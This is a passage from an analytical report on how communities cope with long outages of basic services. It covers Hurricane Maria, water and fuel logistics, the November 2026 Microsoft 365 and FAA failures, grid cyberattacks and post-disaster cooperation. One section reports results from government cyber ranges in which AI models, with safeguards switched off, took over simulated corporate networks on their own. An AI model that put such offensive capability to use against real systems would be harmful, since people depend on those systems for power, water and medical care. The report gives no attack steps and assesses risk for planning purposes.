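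Kishore and colleagues found no clear link between a district's remoteness and its death rate, although remote districts went without services longest. The survey recorded only 38 deaths across eight categories of remoteness, too few to detect anything short of a very large difference, so the result is little evidence that mutual help protected people in the mountains. None of these studies measured informal help, so they cannot show how many lives it saved.

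### What neighbors could not supply

In the Harvard survey, household members blamed delayed or interrupted medical care for about a third of the post-storm deaths. That is only about a dozen deaths, and relatives may misjudge the cause, but registry data are consistent with their accounts. In *A Closer Look at Indirect Causes of Death After Hurricane Maria*, Lugo and Rivera (2023) modeled daily deaths from 2014 to 2018. Between the storm and the end of March 2018, they estimated 587 excess deaths from heart disease, 252 from diabetes, 153 from sepsis and 129 from kidney failure, all with wide margins of error. They found no significant excess from homicide, traffic accidents or falls.

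Cowan and colleagues also found more deaths from heart disease, diabetes, sepsis and kidney disease. Unlike Lugo and Rivera, they found significant rises in suicide, hypertension and chronic respiratory disease. They compared only two years, so some of those rises may reflect ordinary variation. They also found that deaths from chronic disease were more likely to cluster in areas where more residents were over 65 or more households had no car. A neighbor with a car and fuel could help the households without one.

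| Need | What neighbors could do | What had to come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Insulin and other medicines that need cooling | Make ice with a generator and share it | New supplies of the medicine |
| Oxygen and breathing machines at home | Offer an outlet on a generator or solar panels | Fuel for months, and refilled cylinders |
| Dialysis | Drive the patient to a center that is open | Machines, purified water, power and trained staff |
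| Hospital power | Very little | Large generators, parts, mechanics and diesel |

People with generators saved ice for neighbors who needed to keep medicines cold, one community leader told Andrade and colleagues. Local volunteers in "health brigades" knocked on doors to find people who could not leave home, according to FEMA. But 14.4 percent of households in the Harvard survey had trouble getting medicine at all, a problem that ice could not solve.

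Lugo and Rivera estimate that 93 of the excess diabetes deaths occurred in the last eleven days of September. Spoiled insulin probably does not explain such an early peak, since most insulin keeps for about four weeks at room temperature. More likely, some people ran out of insulin and others fell ill and could not get to a doctor, though death certificates cannot confirm this.

Home oxygen depends on power or deliveries, and Maria cut off both. In the survey, 9.5 percent of households reported problems with electric breathing equipment. Cylinders were not an easy alternative because the two factories that made the island's medical gases had also lost power, and federal agencies had to ship liquid oxygen from the mainland. A neighbor's generator can run one machine, but at three gallons of gasoline a day, a small generator needs about 90 gallons a month.

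Dialysis is the clearest limit on what neighbors can do for each other. A patient usually needs three sessions a week, and a standard four-hour session uses about 120 liters of purified water, roughly a month's drinking water for one person. Lugo and Rivera suggest that kidney deaths rose because dialysis centers lost power and their generators were not built to run for long periods. Residents cannot replace a center, but they can help one stay open by bringing it fuel or water, or take patients to another.

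Even FEMA struggled to provide the generators that hospitals needed. Regulations required hospitals to have them, but the storm damaged some and others were inadequate. FEMA had 695 generators in stock when Maria hit, and by the end of November it had received requests from about 1,400 facilities on the island. It judged that only several hundred needed one, but it still could not supply every site on its priority list, and it ran short of small generators in particular.

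These harms were also hard for a community to notice. If 2,975 people died because of the storm, that is about one in every 1,100 residents over six months. A group looking after 200 people would most likely have lost nobody to the hurricane, and could reasonably have believed it had met every need. But at the survey's rates, of the roughly 70 households those people lived in, about ten would have been unable to get medicine and seven would have had breathing equipment without power.

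### Water and food for 200 people

Water shows how quickly the need outgrows what a neighborhood can store. The usual American planning figure is one gallon per person per day for drinking, cooking and basic washing. For 200 people, the totals are:

| Time without supplies | Gallons | Weight | 55-gallon drums |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 600 | 2.3 tonnes | 11 |
| 30 days | 6,000 | 23 tonnes | 109 |
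| 68 days, the average time without running water in the Harvard survey | 13,600 | 51 tonnes | 247 |

A church or school could store a three-day supply in a back room. A month's supply would fill a building and take about 45 trips to move in a pickup truck carrying half a tonne.

Canned food is nearly as heavy. FEMA's grocery boxes weighed 25 to 30 pounds and held about 12 meals. At three meals a day, 200 people would need 50 boxes a day, or 1,500 a month, weighing 17 to 20 tonnes. Rice, beans and other dried foods weigh much less, but cooking them takes water and fuel.

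The 68-day figure may be too high. FEMA reported that 92 percent of customers had water service by November 29, ten weeks after the storm, which is hard to reconcile with an average wait of 68 days. Service may have been intermittent, leaving customers whom the utility counted as connected without water on many days. The Harvard team also sampled heavily in remote districts, where waits were longest.

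People without running water rarely need to replace all of it with bottled water. They can collect rain or use a spring or well, and boiling or bleach makes most such water safe enough to drink. A neighborhood that can draw and treat water from a stream is far better off than one that has only a large stockpile. Poorly treated water can still make people sick, though, and Lugo and Rivera suspect that a shortage of clean water contributed to the deaths from sepsis.

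Sharing supplies does not make them last longer on average. A nonprofit employee told Andrade and colleagues that people had prepared for a week or less, some for only two or three days. If 200 people each needed a gallon of water a day and had enough for four days on average, they would have 800 gallons. Pooling it could keep the worst-prepared families from running out on the first day, which could save lives. But the water would be gone after four days, leaving the group 5,200 gallons short of a 30-day supply.

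### If the mainland had failed too

The response to Maria was slow, but it drew on a country that was mostly working. The water, liquid oxygen and spare generators came from places with power, as did many of the donations. Puerto Ricans who left could go to Florida or New York. In a wider failure, the barges would have stopped coming, and local groups would have had only their own stores to hand out.

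The 2017 hurricane season is some evidence of what happens when several places need help at once. Harvey and Irma hit Texas and Florida in the month before Maria, and by the time Maria arrived, 81 percent of the FEMA staff trained on the agency's supply-tracking system were already committed to those two states. FEMA had used up its contracts for meals, tarps and water and had to look for new suppliers, even though the three hurricanes had left most of the mainland untouched.

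By the end of November, the Army Corps of Engineers had completed 693 generator installations in Puerto Rico, about one for every 5,000 residents. At that rate, a region of 100 million people would need about 20,000 generators, nearly 30 times as many as FEMA had in stock. A blackout without a storm would require fewer, because wind and water would not have damaged the hospitals' own generators. The shortage would then be of diesel, mechanics and parts, which every hospital in the region would need in the same week.

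A failure of computer-run services would be easier to handle than Maria in several ways. Roads and ports would be intact, truck drivers would not be clearing their own wrecked homes, and food in warehouses would still be there. Most places would be a day's drive from a depot, while Puerto Rico was a week away by barge. The difficulty would be moving goods, because fuel pumps need electricity and many warehouses need software to find and release what they hold.

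Such an event would not fit neatly into Quarantelli's scheme. It could stop most services at once, over an area too wide for nearby communities to help, while leaving almost every building standing. Quarantelli drew the criteria from storms, earthquakes and the Chernobyl accident, and noted in the SSRC essay that nobody had yet classed a riot or terrorist attack as a catastrophe. A wide enough outage would still meet the criteria that matter most for supplies.

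The order in which places recover from an AI-era outage would matter as much as the outage's extent, which is a separate technical question. If engineers restored one region in three days, its depots could supply neighboring regions, and communities elsewhere would need to last only until trucks reached them. If every region stayed down for a month, each group of 200 people would have to find its 23 tonnes of water nearby.

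## How AI-enabled attacks and automation failures could disable basic services

Puerto Rico waited months for electricity because a storm had wrecked its grid. A computer failure would do far less physical damage, so the length of the outage would depend mostly on how the failure spread and how quickly engineers could undo it.

### How failures begin and spread

An outage of computer-run services can begin with an AI-enabled cyberattack or with an automation failure, which involves no attacker. Either can cause a cascading failure, in which the loss of one system disables others that depend on it, as in the Texas power and gas shortages. Either can also cause a common-cause failure, in which many systems fail at the same time because they share a flaw, supplier or attacker. Large outages often involve both types of failure.

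| | Mainly cascading | Mainly common-cause |
|---|---|---|
| **Error** | August 2003: a power failure that began in Ohio spread to about 50 million people | July 2024: a faulty update to security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers |
| **Attack** | May 2021: Colonial Pipeline shut its main US fuel line for five days after criminals attacked its business computers, and filling stations in the Southeast ran dry | July 2021: an attack that spread through a software supplier stopped the tills at Coop, a Swedish grocery chain, which closed most of its 800 stores |

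Both attacks in the table predate today's AI models. AI could make either kind of attack cheaper, but its larger effect may be to let attackers target more organizations at once. A human team can work on only a few at a time, while an attacker running many copies of a capable model could work on hundreds. Those organizations would then fail together even if they shared no software or supplier.

As in Texas, how widely a failure spreads matters to neighbors because places that escape it can share power and supplies. A cascade spreads through connections over time, so operators can sometimes protect other places by cutting a link. A common-cause failure can hit every place at once. It can also be easier to repair, since one correction may work everywhere, but someone still has to apply it. After the 2024 update, technicians had to restart many of the crashed computers by hand, one at a time.

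### Microsoft 365 and the FAA, November 2026

Two American automation failures on consecutive days in November 2026 show how these patterns combine. On November 12, many customers of Microsoft 365, which offices around the world use for email, calls and documents, lost access to their mailboxes. The disruption lasted from 16:20 UTC that day until 16:10 UTC the next, according to *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, a summary of Microsoft's final account by the consultancy 365Fanatic.

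A defect in a July software update for the gateway servers that pass traffic to the email service caused the outage. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, explains that Microsoft's load tests missed the defect because they focused on weaker machines, while the defect was worse on newer ones. The servers ran normally for more than three months. According to Microsoft's final *Post Incident Report* (2026), on November 12 planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams calling and chat service had shifted to the email gateways, and North American use was at its peak. The company said it could normally have handled all three conditions together.

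When a server stopped responding, the system moved its traffic to the servers that were still working, which then hit the same defect. The load on the remaining servers rises faster as more fail. If 14 percent are missing, about the share in Microsoft's preliminary account, each remaining server carries 16 percent more traffic, and if half are missing, its load doubles. Within two hours more than 80 percent of the servers were unresponsive, and the rest would have faced five times their usual load.

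The outage was both a common-cause failure, because the servers shared one defect, and a cascade, because each server lost pushed more traffic onto the others. Kelly's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), which reports a Microsoft executive's explanation, uses the phrase "cascading failure" in its headline. Spare servers usually protect against the loss of one machine, but they gave little protection here because they all had the same defect.

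Recovery was slow because servers that came back online faced a backlog of traffic and failed again. Microsoft said it had not designed its automated recovery for so broad a failure, and its usual rollback methods could not quickly reverse a months-old change. Engineers had to write a new update instead.

The next afternoon the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped all departures in the United States. The stop lasted from 3:54 to 8:15 p.m. Eastern time and began with some 3,500 planes in the air, according to *Cascade Failure* (Kuo, 2026), a blog post critical of the administration. A contractor, L3Harris, had been replacing copper wire with fiber-optic line at an FAA site in El Dorado, Arkansas. Soon after a technician there switched on a new router, it began sending connection requests through the agency's telecommunications network, about 1,000 every four or five seconds according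 to Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy.

Older equipment on the network could not handle the flood of data. According to ABC News' *FAA leader to face Congress* (2026), controllers at 17 of the 22 regional centers that direct high-altitude traffic reported intermittent radar and communications on both their primary and backup lines. The backup protected against a cut cable, but it used the same network as the primary line, so the flood disrupted both. Officials first traced the failure to this one router, but a second, installed in Texas a few weeks earlier, had also malfunctioned.

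The cause of the Arkansas router's behavior is still in dispute. L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router. ABC News' *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* (2026) reports that FAA administrator Bryan Bedford told Congress that a fault in the main fiber line had kept the device from configuring itself, and called it a "bad installation." The manufacturer said the device had worked as the installer configured it. Airways Magazine's *Duffy Points to Arkansas Router Error in FAA Ground Stop* reports that Duffy also told senators that poor network monitoring had contributed. These accounts are partly compatible. Technicians had installed the same kind of device at least 68 times before without trouble.

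As far as anyone has found, neither outage was an attack. Konkel (2026) reported in *Legacy tech issue led to FAA's nationwide ground stop* that officials saw no sign of an attack in the ground stop and no link to the Microsoft failure. Some politicians and commentators still suspected an attack. The explanations from Microsoft and the FAA involve ordinary software and equipment rather than AI.

The FAA could respond to its failure by landing the planes already in the air and keeping the rest on the ground. This was safe but expensive, and thousands of cancellations followed over the next few days. Water systems and hospitals can't pause for four hours like that. Engineers in both cases also had electricity, working phones and colleagues elsewhere whose systems were fine. In a wider failure, they would have to make the same repairs without some of these resources.

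### How far AI hacking has come

The best public evidence on attacks comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. It builds simulated networks, called cyber ranges, that a model tries to take over. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that imitates a small, weakly defended company. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version finished that range in six of ten attempts, up from three, and became the first to complete a range that simulates an industrial control system, doing so in three of ten attempts.

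The institute then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run without human help, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Its fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organizations to reassess their resilience now, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*.

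The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, so the public versions would behave differently. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Success was more limited in a second set of tests, on real software and hardware. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular, the model solved 63 percent of the easy challenges, 30 percent of the medium ones, 39 percent of the hard ones and none in the top "Elite" category. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 14 percent of the easy challenges, 15 percent of the medium ones and 17 percent of the hard ones.

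Researchers are also using AI to find flaws in software that much of the internet uses. On October 21, 2026, the maintainers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70 percent of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Researchers had found them with the help of OpenAI and Google models, The Next Web reported that month. Word of the flaws leaked early, and TechTarget reported that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By October 26, attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but SC Media UK had found no reports of mass attacks.

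The fixes therefore came in time for most sites. The episode still shows how a single flaw in shared software could make many systems fail at once, and how organizations may shut down their own services as a precaution, which also leaves people without them.

On December 5 Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They withheld the methods and named no algorithms. They said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027. Computers use cryptography to check who is giving them instructions, so a practical break in a widely used method could cause failures in an unusually wide range of systems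 at once. The statement gives no indication that anyone can use the weaknesses to shut off a service today.

### From a simulated network to a power grid

Despite its name, Zero Energy imitates a company's computer network. The results are strong evidence that models can get through a reasonably secure network of that kind on their own, which until recently took skilled people. Causing a blackout would be considerably harder, because an attacker would also have to avoid detection by people who are watching, affect physical equipment that differs from one utility to the next, and keep crews from switching the power back on.

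The industrial control test more closely resembles a grid, and the model failed it in seven of ten attempts. But that was an older model, and scores rose so fast between April and December that its failure rate is weak evidence about current models. The lack of defenders is a more lasting limitation. It matters more for large grid operators with staff on duty all night than for organizations that do little monitoring of their own.

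These tests measured whether a model gained access. They did not measure how long an outage would last, which matters most to people without power.

### What attacks on energy systems have done so far

Three attacks on European energy systems give some evidence about recovery.

| Attack | Who lost power | For how long | How service continued or resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, December 2015 | About 225,000 customers of three regional distributors | One to six hours | Crews drove to substations and restored power by hand |
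| Ukraine, December 2016 | Part of Kyiv, equal to about a fifth of the city's electricity use at that hour | About an hour | Staff switched to manual control |
| Poland, December 2025 | Nobody | No outage | Plants kept running while grid operators lost remote contact with many of them |

The 2015 figures come from an analysis by Robert Lee, Michael Assante and Tim Conway for the North American grid's information-sharing center and the SANS Institute, a security training organization. The Ukrainian distributors restored service within hours, but they ran their networks in a limited way for some time afterward because they could no longer rely on their control systems.

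Poland's national computer emergency team, CERT Polska, reported in January 2026 on the late December 2025 attack. The attack affected about 30 wind and solar farms and a plant that heats the homes of almost half a million customers. The farms kept generating and the heating stayed on, but a successful one could have left many people without heat or electricity in winter.

These were small outages. Even if every affected customer in Ukraine had waited the full six hours in 2015, the total would have been 1.35 million customer-hours. The US Energy Information Administration found that the average American customer was without power for about five and a half hours in 2022, which across roughly 160 million customers comes to about 2.4 million customer-hours a day. The 2015 attack, the first known blackout caused by hackers, therefore interrupted roughly half as much electricity service as Americans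 lose on an average day to storms, trees and worn-out equipment.

Joe Slowik, then an analyst at the industrial security company Dragos, argued in 2019 that the 2016 attack was meant to damage equipment but failed to because the attackers made mistakes. If he is right, the outage lasted only an hour partly because of luck. Three cases are also limited evidence, and each involved a single country whose neighbors were still connected and able to help.

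### Is automation wearing away the manual fallback?

Ukrainian crews could restore power by hand because their grid still had hand-operated equipment and people who knew how to use it. In 2016, Kim Zetter reported in Wired that many American systems had no such manual backup. Concerned about the same weakness, Congress ordered a pilot program in December 2019 to study whether simpler, human-operated controls could replace some automated ones.

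In the 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation," the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that people who oversee reliable machines lose the skills they need to take over because they rarely have to use them. Researchers have tested this more carefully in aviation than at any utility. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with various amounts of automation switched off. The pilots could still handle the controls and read the instruments fairly well, even with little recent practice, but they had more trouble with mental work such as keeping track of where the plane was and what should happen next.

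If grid and water operators are like the pilots, they could still turn a valve or close a switch when the screens are blank, but they would have more trouble knowing which one to operate and in what order. This is only an analogy from sixteen pilots, but it fits what has happened in other services.

**Emergency calls.** In April 2014, a call-routing center in Colorado stopped assigning 911 calls because its software had reached a preset limit. The Federal Communications Commission found that more than 6,600 calls in seven states failed over six hours. The company that ran the center had a second one in Miami, but the system did not switch to it automatically. A woman in Seattle dialed 911 at least 37 times while a man broke into her home. Some centers have since begun using AI to answer non-emergency calls, and TechCrunch reported in 2025 that one startup's voice assistant was doing so at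 more than a dozen. This frees dispatchers for urgent work, but if the assistant fails, its calls return to the same small staff.

After a cyberattack on Suffolk County, New York, in September 2022, emergency dispatchers wrote down calls by hand for weeks. The service kept running, which is good evidence that paper still works. But handling calls on paper takes longer, and a blackout would also bring more of them.

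**Payments.** In July 2021, Coop stores in Sweden had food, staff and electricity, but most could not sell anything because their tills did not work and few Swedes carried enough cash to make a difference. In 2025, Sweden's central bank agreed with banks, card companies and shops on a plan to let people buy food, medicine and fuel by card during data outages of up to seven days. The target date is July 2026.

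Arkansas City, Kansas, switched its water treatment plant to manual operation after a cyber incident in September 2024, and residents kept getting safe water. A small plant with experienced operators can do this more easily than a large network that a few people run from a distant control room.

These cases show that manual methods still exist in many places but handle less traffic than the automated service they replace. Nobody appears to have measured how many utilities could run by hand, or for how long, so it is unclear whether this fallback is shrinking overall. Automation also prevents many outages and shortens others by rerouting power around a fault within seconds. It will probably make failures less frequent but harder to recover from.

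### Seventy-two hours without grid power

Suppose the power fails across several states at noon on a weekday and stays off for three days, but roads and buildings are intact. Each basic service has some reserve.

| Service | What keeps it going | Evidence on how long |
|---|---|---|
| Card payments | Battery terminals, if the shop's network and the bank's systems still work | Many shops stop selling at once |
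| Fuel sales | Filling stations with their own generator | Most pumps stop at once. Four days after Sandy, 67 percent of stations in the New York area had no gasoline for sale, according to the Energy Information Administration |
| Cell sites | Batteries, and generators at some sites | Often several hours on batteries. A federal rule of 2007 would have required eight hours, but never took effect. California has required 72 hours in areas of high fire risk since 2020 |
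| Water | Tanks and towers that drain by gravity, and generators at some pumping stations | Commonly about a day of stored water, and less where pumps feed homes directly. Parts of Cleveland lost water within hours in August 2003 |
| Hospitals | Generators and stored fuel | The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, expects plans that cover 96 hours without outside support. It does not require 96 hours of fuel on site |

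In the first eight hours, most households notice little beyond the loss of lights, refrigeration and internet. Phones work, though networks are crowded. People in tall buildings lose water first, because upper floors depend on electric pumps. People without cash have trouble buying things, and those without a full tank have trouble refueling. Hospitals start their generators within seconds, but generators can fail, as they did at NYU Langone Medical Center in Manhattan on the night Hurricane Sandy hit. Staff there carried about 300 patients down the stairs and moved them to other hospitals.

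Eight to 24 hours into the outage, cell sites without generators lose service as their batteries run down. A volunteer network like Occupy Sandy would have most of the first day to recruit people online, but would then have to work without those online tools. Neighbors who had exchanged addresses by then would be much better off than those who had exchanged only phone numbers.

On the second day, storage tanks empty in places where the pumps have no backup. Low pressure can let dirty water into pipes, so officials tell people to boil tap water, which households with electric stoves cannot do. Detroit residents had to boil water for days after the 2003 blackout, although power came back much sooner.

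On the third day, almost everything that still works depends on diesel, including the hospitals, the better-equipped pumping stations and the remaining cell sites. A 500-kilowatt generator at full load burns roughly 35 gallons an hour, so a hospital with 2,500 gallons would run out after about 71 hours. At half load, the same fuel might last more than five days. To get more, the hospital has to place an order and have it accepted, the trucking company has to reach its drivers, and the fuel depot needs power to load the trucks. Each of these steps is easy on a normal day but relies on a service in the table.

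This timeline is much less certain than a table makes it look. The most thorough official study of such an outage is *Surviving a Catastrophic Power Outage* (2018) by the National Infrastructure Advisory Council, a group of executives and officials that advised the US president. *What a doomsday cyberattack could look like* (Skinner, 2026) draws on it. The council noted that a hospital might get power back first but be unable to open because its water and sewage systems were down. It also admitted that experts do not properly understand how the sectors depend on one another, or how long each could run without electricity.

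That admission matters because the durations in the table come from rules, plans and single disasters, and each describes one service in an event where the others mostly worked. A cell site with 72 hours of fuel may fail sooner if the cable linking it to the network runs through a building with only eight hours' worth. Nobody can safely switch off a whole region as a test, so a real regional failure would be the first full test of these dependencies.

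### Long and wide, or short and patchy

The advisory council planned for a blackout that would last several weeks to months, cover several states and affect tens of millions of people, more than the usual help from other utilities could handle. It assumed that the event would damage physical equipment and might include a cyberattack.

In 2015, Lloyd's, the London insurance market, and researchers at the University of Cambridge published a scenario of a similar size, in which an attack leaves 93 million people in 15 American states and Washington, DC, without power. Some areas have electricity again within 24 hours, and others wait for weeks. The scenario's designers called the event improbable but technologically possible. They built it to help insurers think about extreme losses, so it provides little evidence of how likely such an attack is.

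William Banks, a law professor at Syracuse University, told Skinner that customers could be without power for "days or weeks" after a successful breach. Emerson Brooking, a specialist in international security, expects a slower start, in which a major attack could "look boring, at least at first." Brooking expects attackers to use a weak system to reach more important ones, and responders to then take further systems offline as a precaution. Colonial Pipeline and the website operators in October both took systems offline this way, which makes this a more convincing route to a wide outage than a single dramatic attack.

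Skeptics can point to past attacks and outages. The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer argued in a 2021 article in International Security that hackers face a trade-off between speed, the size of the effect and control over it, so improving one usually worsens another. He studied five Russian operations against Ukraine, including both blackouts, and found that years of effort had produced little strategic gain. Russian missiles and drones have since done far more damage to the same grid. Utilities also have decades of practice at restoring power after storms. The Iberian blackout of April 2025 was an accident that took down two national grids, and operators had restored nearly all of the supply by the next morning.

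The disagreement depends mainly on two things, and AI affects them differently. The first is how many places an attacker can hit at once. Maschmeyer's trade-off relies on operations taking time and skill, and that part of the argument is considerably weaker when a model can take over a secure test network in an afternoon for less than $200. Defenders have the same models, and the PHP fixes show that they can act first, but a utility cannot patch its equipment as quickly as a website can.

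The other is whether the power stays off. To keep it off, an attacker would have to cause lasting physical damage or keep defeating the repair crews, and there is no public evidence that AI makes either much easier. The strongest case for a long outage therefore rests on many modest failures in the same week, rather than one sophisticated attack on the grid. Those failures would leave each utility, hospital and phone company short of the specialists, spare parts and fuel that it would normally borrow from the others.

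On present evidence, a patchy outage that lasts hours or a few days is much more likely than a national one that lasts for weeks. Confidence in that should be moderate, because human teams carried out the three attacks on energy systems between 2015 and 2025, and AI-enabled attacks may differ. In a patchy outage, a neighborhood group with three days of stored water could probably manage on it, or send someone to a town with power for more. In the national outage the council planned for, that water would run out weeks too early, and the next town would be looking for water too.

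## Whether people still cooperate when someone may be to blame

In the first hours of a wide outage, the public cannot tell a cyberattack from a faulty software update, and engineers may need days to find the cause. Most of the evidence that survivors help one another comes from storms and earthquakes, which people don't suspect anyone of causing. If people suspect an attack, they might avoid strangers, turn on a group they associate with the attacker, or refuse help from officials they think are lying.

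Disasters that begin with extreme weather can also have human causes. New Orleans flooded because its flood defenses failed, and many Texans blamed the grid operator and the state's politicians for the 2021 blackout. Neighbors helped one another in both cases, but neither disaster involved an attacker or much doubt about what had happened.

### Shared loss and disputed harm

A therapeutic community is the rise in solidarity that often appears among survivors of a disaster. The sociologist Charles Fritz explained it in *Disasters and Mental Health* (1996), which he wrote in 1961 to ask why large disasters left survivors in such good mental health. In his account, survivors have been through the same event and can see what others have lost. The damage makes the urgent jobs obvious, and status and old quarrels matter less for a while because the danger came from outside and hit rich and poor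 alike. Doing those jobs together makes people feel useful and close to one another, so they go on helping. *The Therapeutic Community Revisited* (1977) credits the concept to Fritz and another sociologist, Allen Barton, who thought that people who escaped harm sympathize more with victims they know and do not blame.

Fritz drew the idea from people under enemy attack as well as from natural disasters. He had served in wartime England and then worked on the US survey of the effects of bombing on German cities, where morale held up better than the bombers expected.

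Disasters that people blame on someone sometimes leave lasting distrust and conflict, a condition called a corrosive community. Freudenburg (1997), in *Contamination, Corrosion and the Social Order*, gives three reasons why technological disasters do more social damage than natural ones. The harm is often ambiguous because people cannot see contamination, may be unable to measure it afterward, and can never be sure it has ended. Lawyers trying to limit their clients' liability end up blaming the victims, which divides the town and delays recovery. And people stop trusting the institutions they depend on, because someone whose job was to prevent the disaster failed to.

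The best-studied case is Cordova, an Alaskan fishing town of about 2,350 people. In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled 11 million gallons of oil into the waters the town's boats depended on. *Long-Term Community Impacts of the Exxon Valdez Oil Spill* (Picou and Martin, 2007) reports a telephone survey of 372 residents 17 years after the spill. Of those who gave an opinion, 64 percent thought the town was more fragmented than before the spill, and 90 percent said the local economy had gotten worse.

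Lawsuits seem to have prolonged the damage. In 1994 a jury awarded more than $5 billion in punitive damages, and Exxon was still appealing when the interviews took place. Residents who were suing averaged 15.0 on a 0-to-70 depression scale, against 8.4 for other residents. In 1992, people with fishing jobs were more stressed than others even after the researchers allowed for who was suing. By 2000 that difference had disappeared, while the gap between litigants and other residents had grown. *Disaster, Litigation, And The Corrosive Community* (Picou, Marshall and Gill, 2004) concludes that litigation itself prevents timely recovery. Some of the gap probably reflects larger losses among those who sued, since occupation is only a rough measure of how much a person lost in the spill.

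Cordova's residents still trusted one another, though. About 40 percent did not trust the federal government at all, but 88 percent gave friends one of the two highest trust ratings, and 89 percent did the same for relatives. Nearly all still thought the town was a good place to raise children.

Contamination does not always lead to conflict. Aronoff and Joel's *Toxic Contamination and Communities* describes two contaminated places whose residents responded by consensus. Solidarity after natural disasters does not always last, either. A 2010 review of the psychological research by Bonanno, Brewin and colleagues notes that survivors often get immediate support from family and friends, but that the stress of a disaster tends to wear relationships down. Cooperation and conflict may therefore be partly two stages of the same disaster.

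| | Storm | Oil spill at Cordova | Wide outage of unknown cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can people see the harm? | Yes | Oil on the beaches, but not its effect on the fish | Dark streets, but not an intruder who is still in the system |
| Do they know when it is over? | Usually | No; the herring had not recovered 17 years later | They know when power returns, but not whether it will fail again |
| Whom can they blame? | Officials who prepared badly | One company | An attacker, a supplier, the utility or the government |
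| Who may profit? | Contractors | Residents who worked on the cleanup | Sellers of fuel and generators |

This comparison suggests that an outage would be more like a storm in its first days and more like an oil spill later, with neighbors cooperating when they most needed to and then arguing over who should pay. Those arguments could start sooner if the outage were long and unexplained.

### Hostile attacks

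The attacks of September 11, 2001, were deliberate, and for the first hour or so nobody knew whether more planes were coming. Thousands of people who fled south through Manhattan were stranded at the water. Mulvaney writes that boats had been picking people up for almost two hours when the Coast Guard called for "all available boats" at 10:45 a.m. Roughly 800 mariners on at least 150 vessels took nearly half a million people off the island. The University of Delaware's *On 9/11, America's Dunkirk*, about research by James Kendra and Tricia Wachtendorf, says the evacuation took nine hours.

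*Excerpt from American Dunkirk*, which Power & Motoryacht published from Kendra and Wachtendorf's book, says exact numbers will probably never be known. If the usual figures are right, each vessel carried more than 3,000 people on average, so large ferries must have carried many of the passengers. Their crews already had boats, skills and marine radios. Many were extending organizations, like the core of Occupy Sandy.

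The attack also seems to have given people a reason to help. For *A Need to Help*, Lowe and Fothergill interviewed 20 spontaneous volunteers and three Red Cross professionals within a month of the attack. Most of the 23 had never volunteered before. They felt targeted as New Yorkers and Americans, and saw helping as a way to stop feeling helpless. *60,000 Disaster Victims Speak* (Norris, Friedman and Watson, 2002) lists intentional violence among the features of a disaster that call for early mental health support. Lowe and Fothergill's interviews show that people can be badly shaken and still want to help. But the researchers looked for people who had volunteered or tried to, so the study cannot show how many others stayed away.

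Official control was the volunteers' main obstacle. The sites were crime scenes, so staff had to identify and screen people, and there were far more offers of help than jobs. One writer who spoke Korean got into the center for victims' families by claiming that another site had sent her. After a cyberattack, investigators might similarly close a substation or data center to the people who usually repair it.

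Some people also directed their anger at Muslims. The FBI recorded 28 anti-Muslim hate crimes in 2000 and 481 in 2001. As in Algiers Point after Katrina, solidarity among some neighbors coexisted with violence against others.

When bombs exploded on London Underground trains in July 2005, survivors did not at first know what had happened, and the operator initially blamed a power surge. The psychologist John Drury and colleagues (2009) collected survivors' accounts and found many more reports of people helping one another than of selfish behavior. They argue that people in danger together come to see themselves as one group. If they are right, cooperation depends less on what caused the danger than on whether people feel they share it.

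The anthrax letters of autumn 2001 are closer to what Freudenburg had in mind, because nobody could see the spores or knew who had sent them. Officials quickly tested and treated US Senate staff but kept Washington's Brentwood mail center open for several more days, and two of its workers died. In focus groups that Janice Blanchard and colleagues reported in 2005, workers described unequal treatment and a loss of trust in public health agencies. Here too, the workers mainly distrusted institutions, though the researchers did not ask whether they had stopped helping one another.

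### Ukraine's blackouts

Since October 2022, Russia has repeatedly attacked Ukraine's power plants and grid, so Ukrainians have lived through outages knowing who caused them. People in Kyiv apartment buildings left water, snacks and medicine in elevators for anyone trapped when the power failed. Residents of some buildings pooled money for generators, and cafés with power let people charge their phones. As neighbors helped one another, the government opened thousands of heated "Points of Invincibility" with electricity and internet access.

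Surveys are consistent with these reports. The Charities Aid Foundation's World Giving Index ranks countries by how many people say they have recently helped a stranger, given money or volunteered. Ukraine rose from tenth place in the 2022 edition to second in 2023. About 78 percent of Ukrainians said they had helped a stranger in the past month. These results reflect the war as a whole, not just the blackouts, and people surveyed during a war may feel some pressure to say they helped.

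The effect may fade. Ukraine had slipped to seventh place by the 2024 edition. *Shared dysphoric experiences activate identity fusion, but not forever* reports a similar decline in six online surveys between 2017 and 2022, in which people's sense of being one with their country rose when COVID-19 arrived and fell as it subsided.

Even with an obvious foreign enemy to blame, Ukrainians have directed some of their anger over the outages at other Ukrainians. People in Odesa blocked streets to protest long outages, and residents elsewhere complained that some buildings always seemed to keep their lights on. In November 2025, during daily power cuts, anti-corruption investigators alleged a kickback scheme worth about $100 million involving the state nuclear power company, and two ministers lost their jobs.

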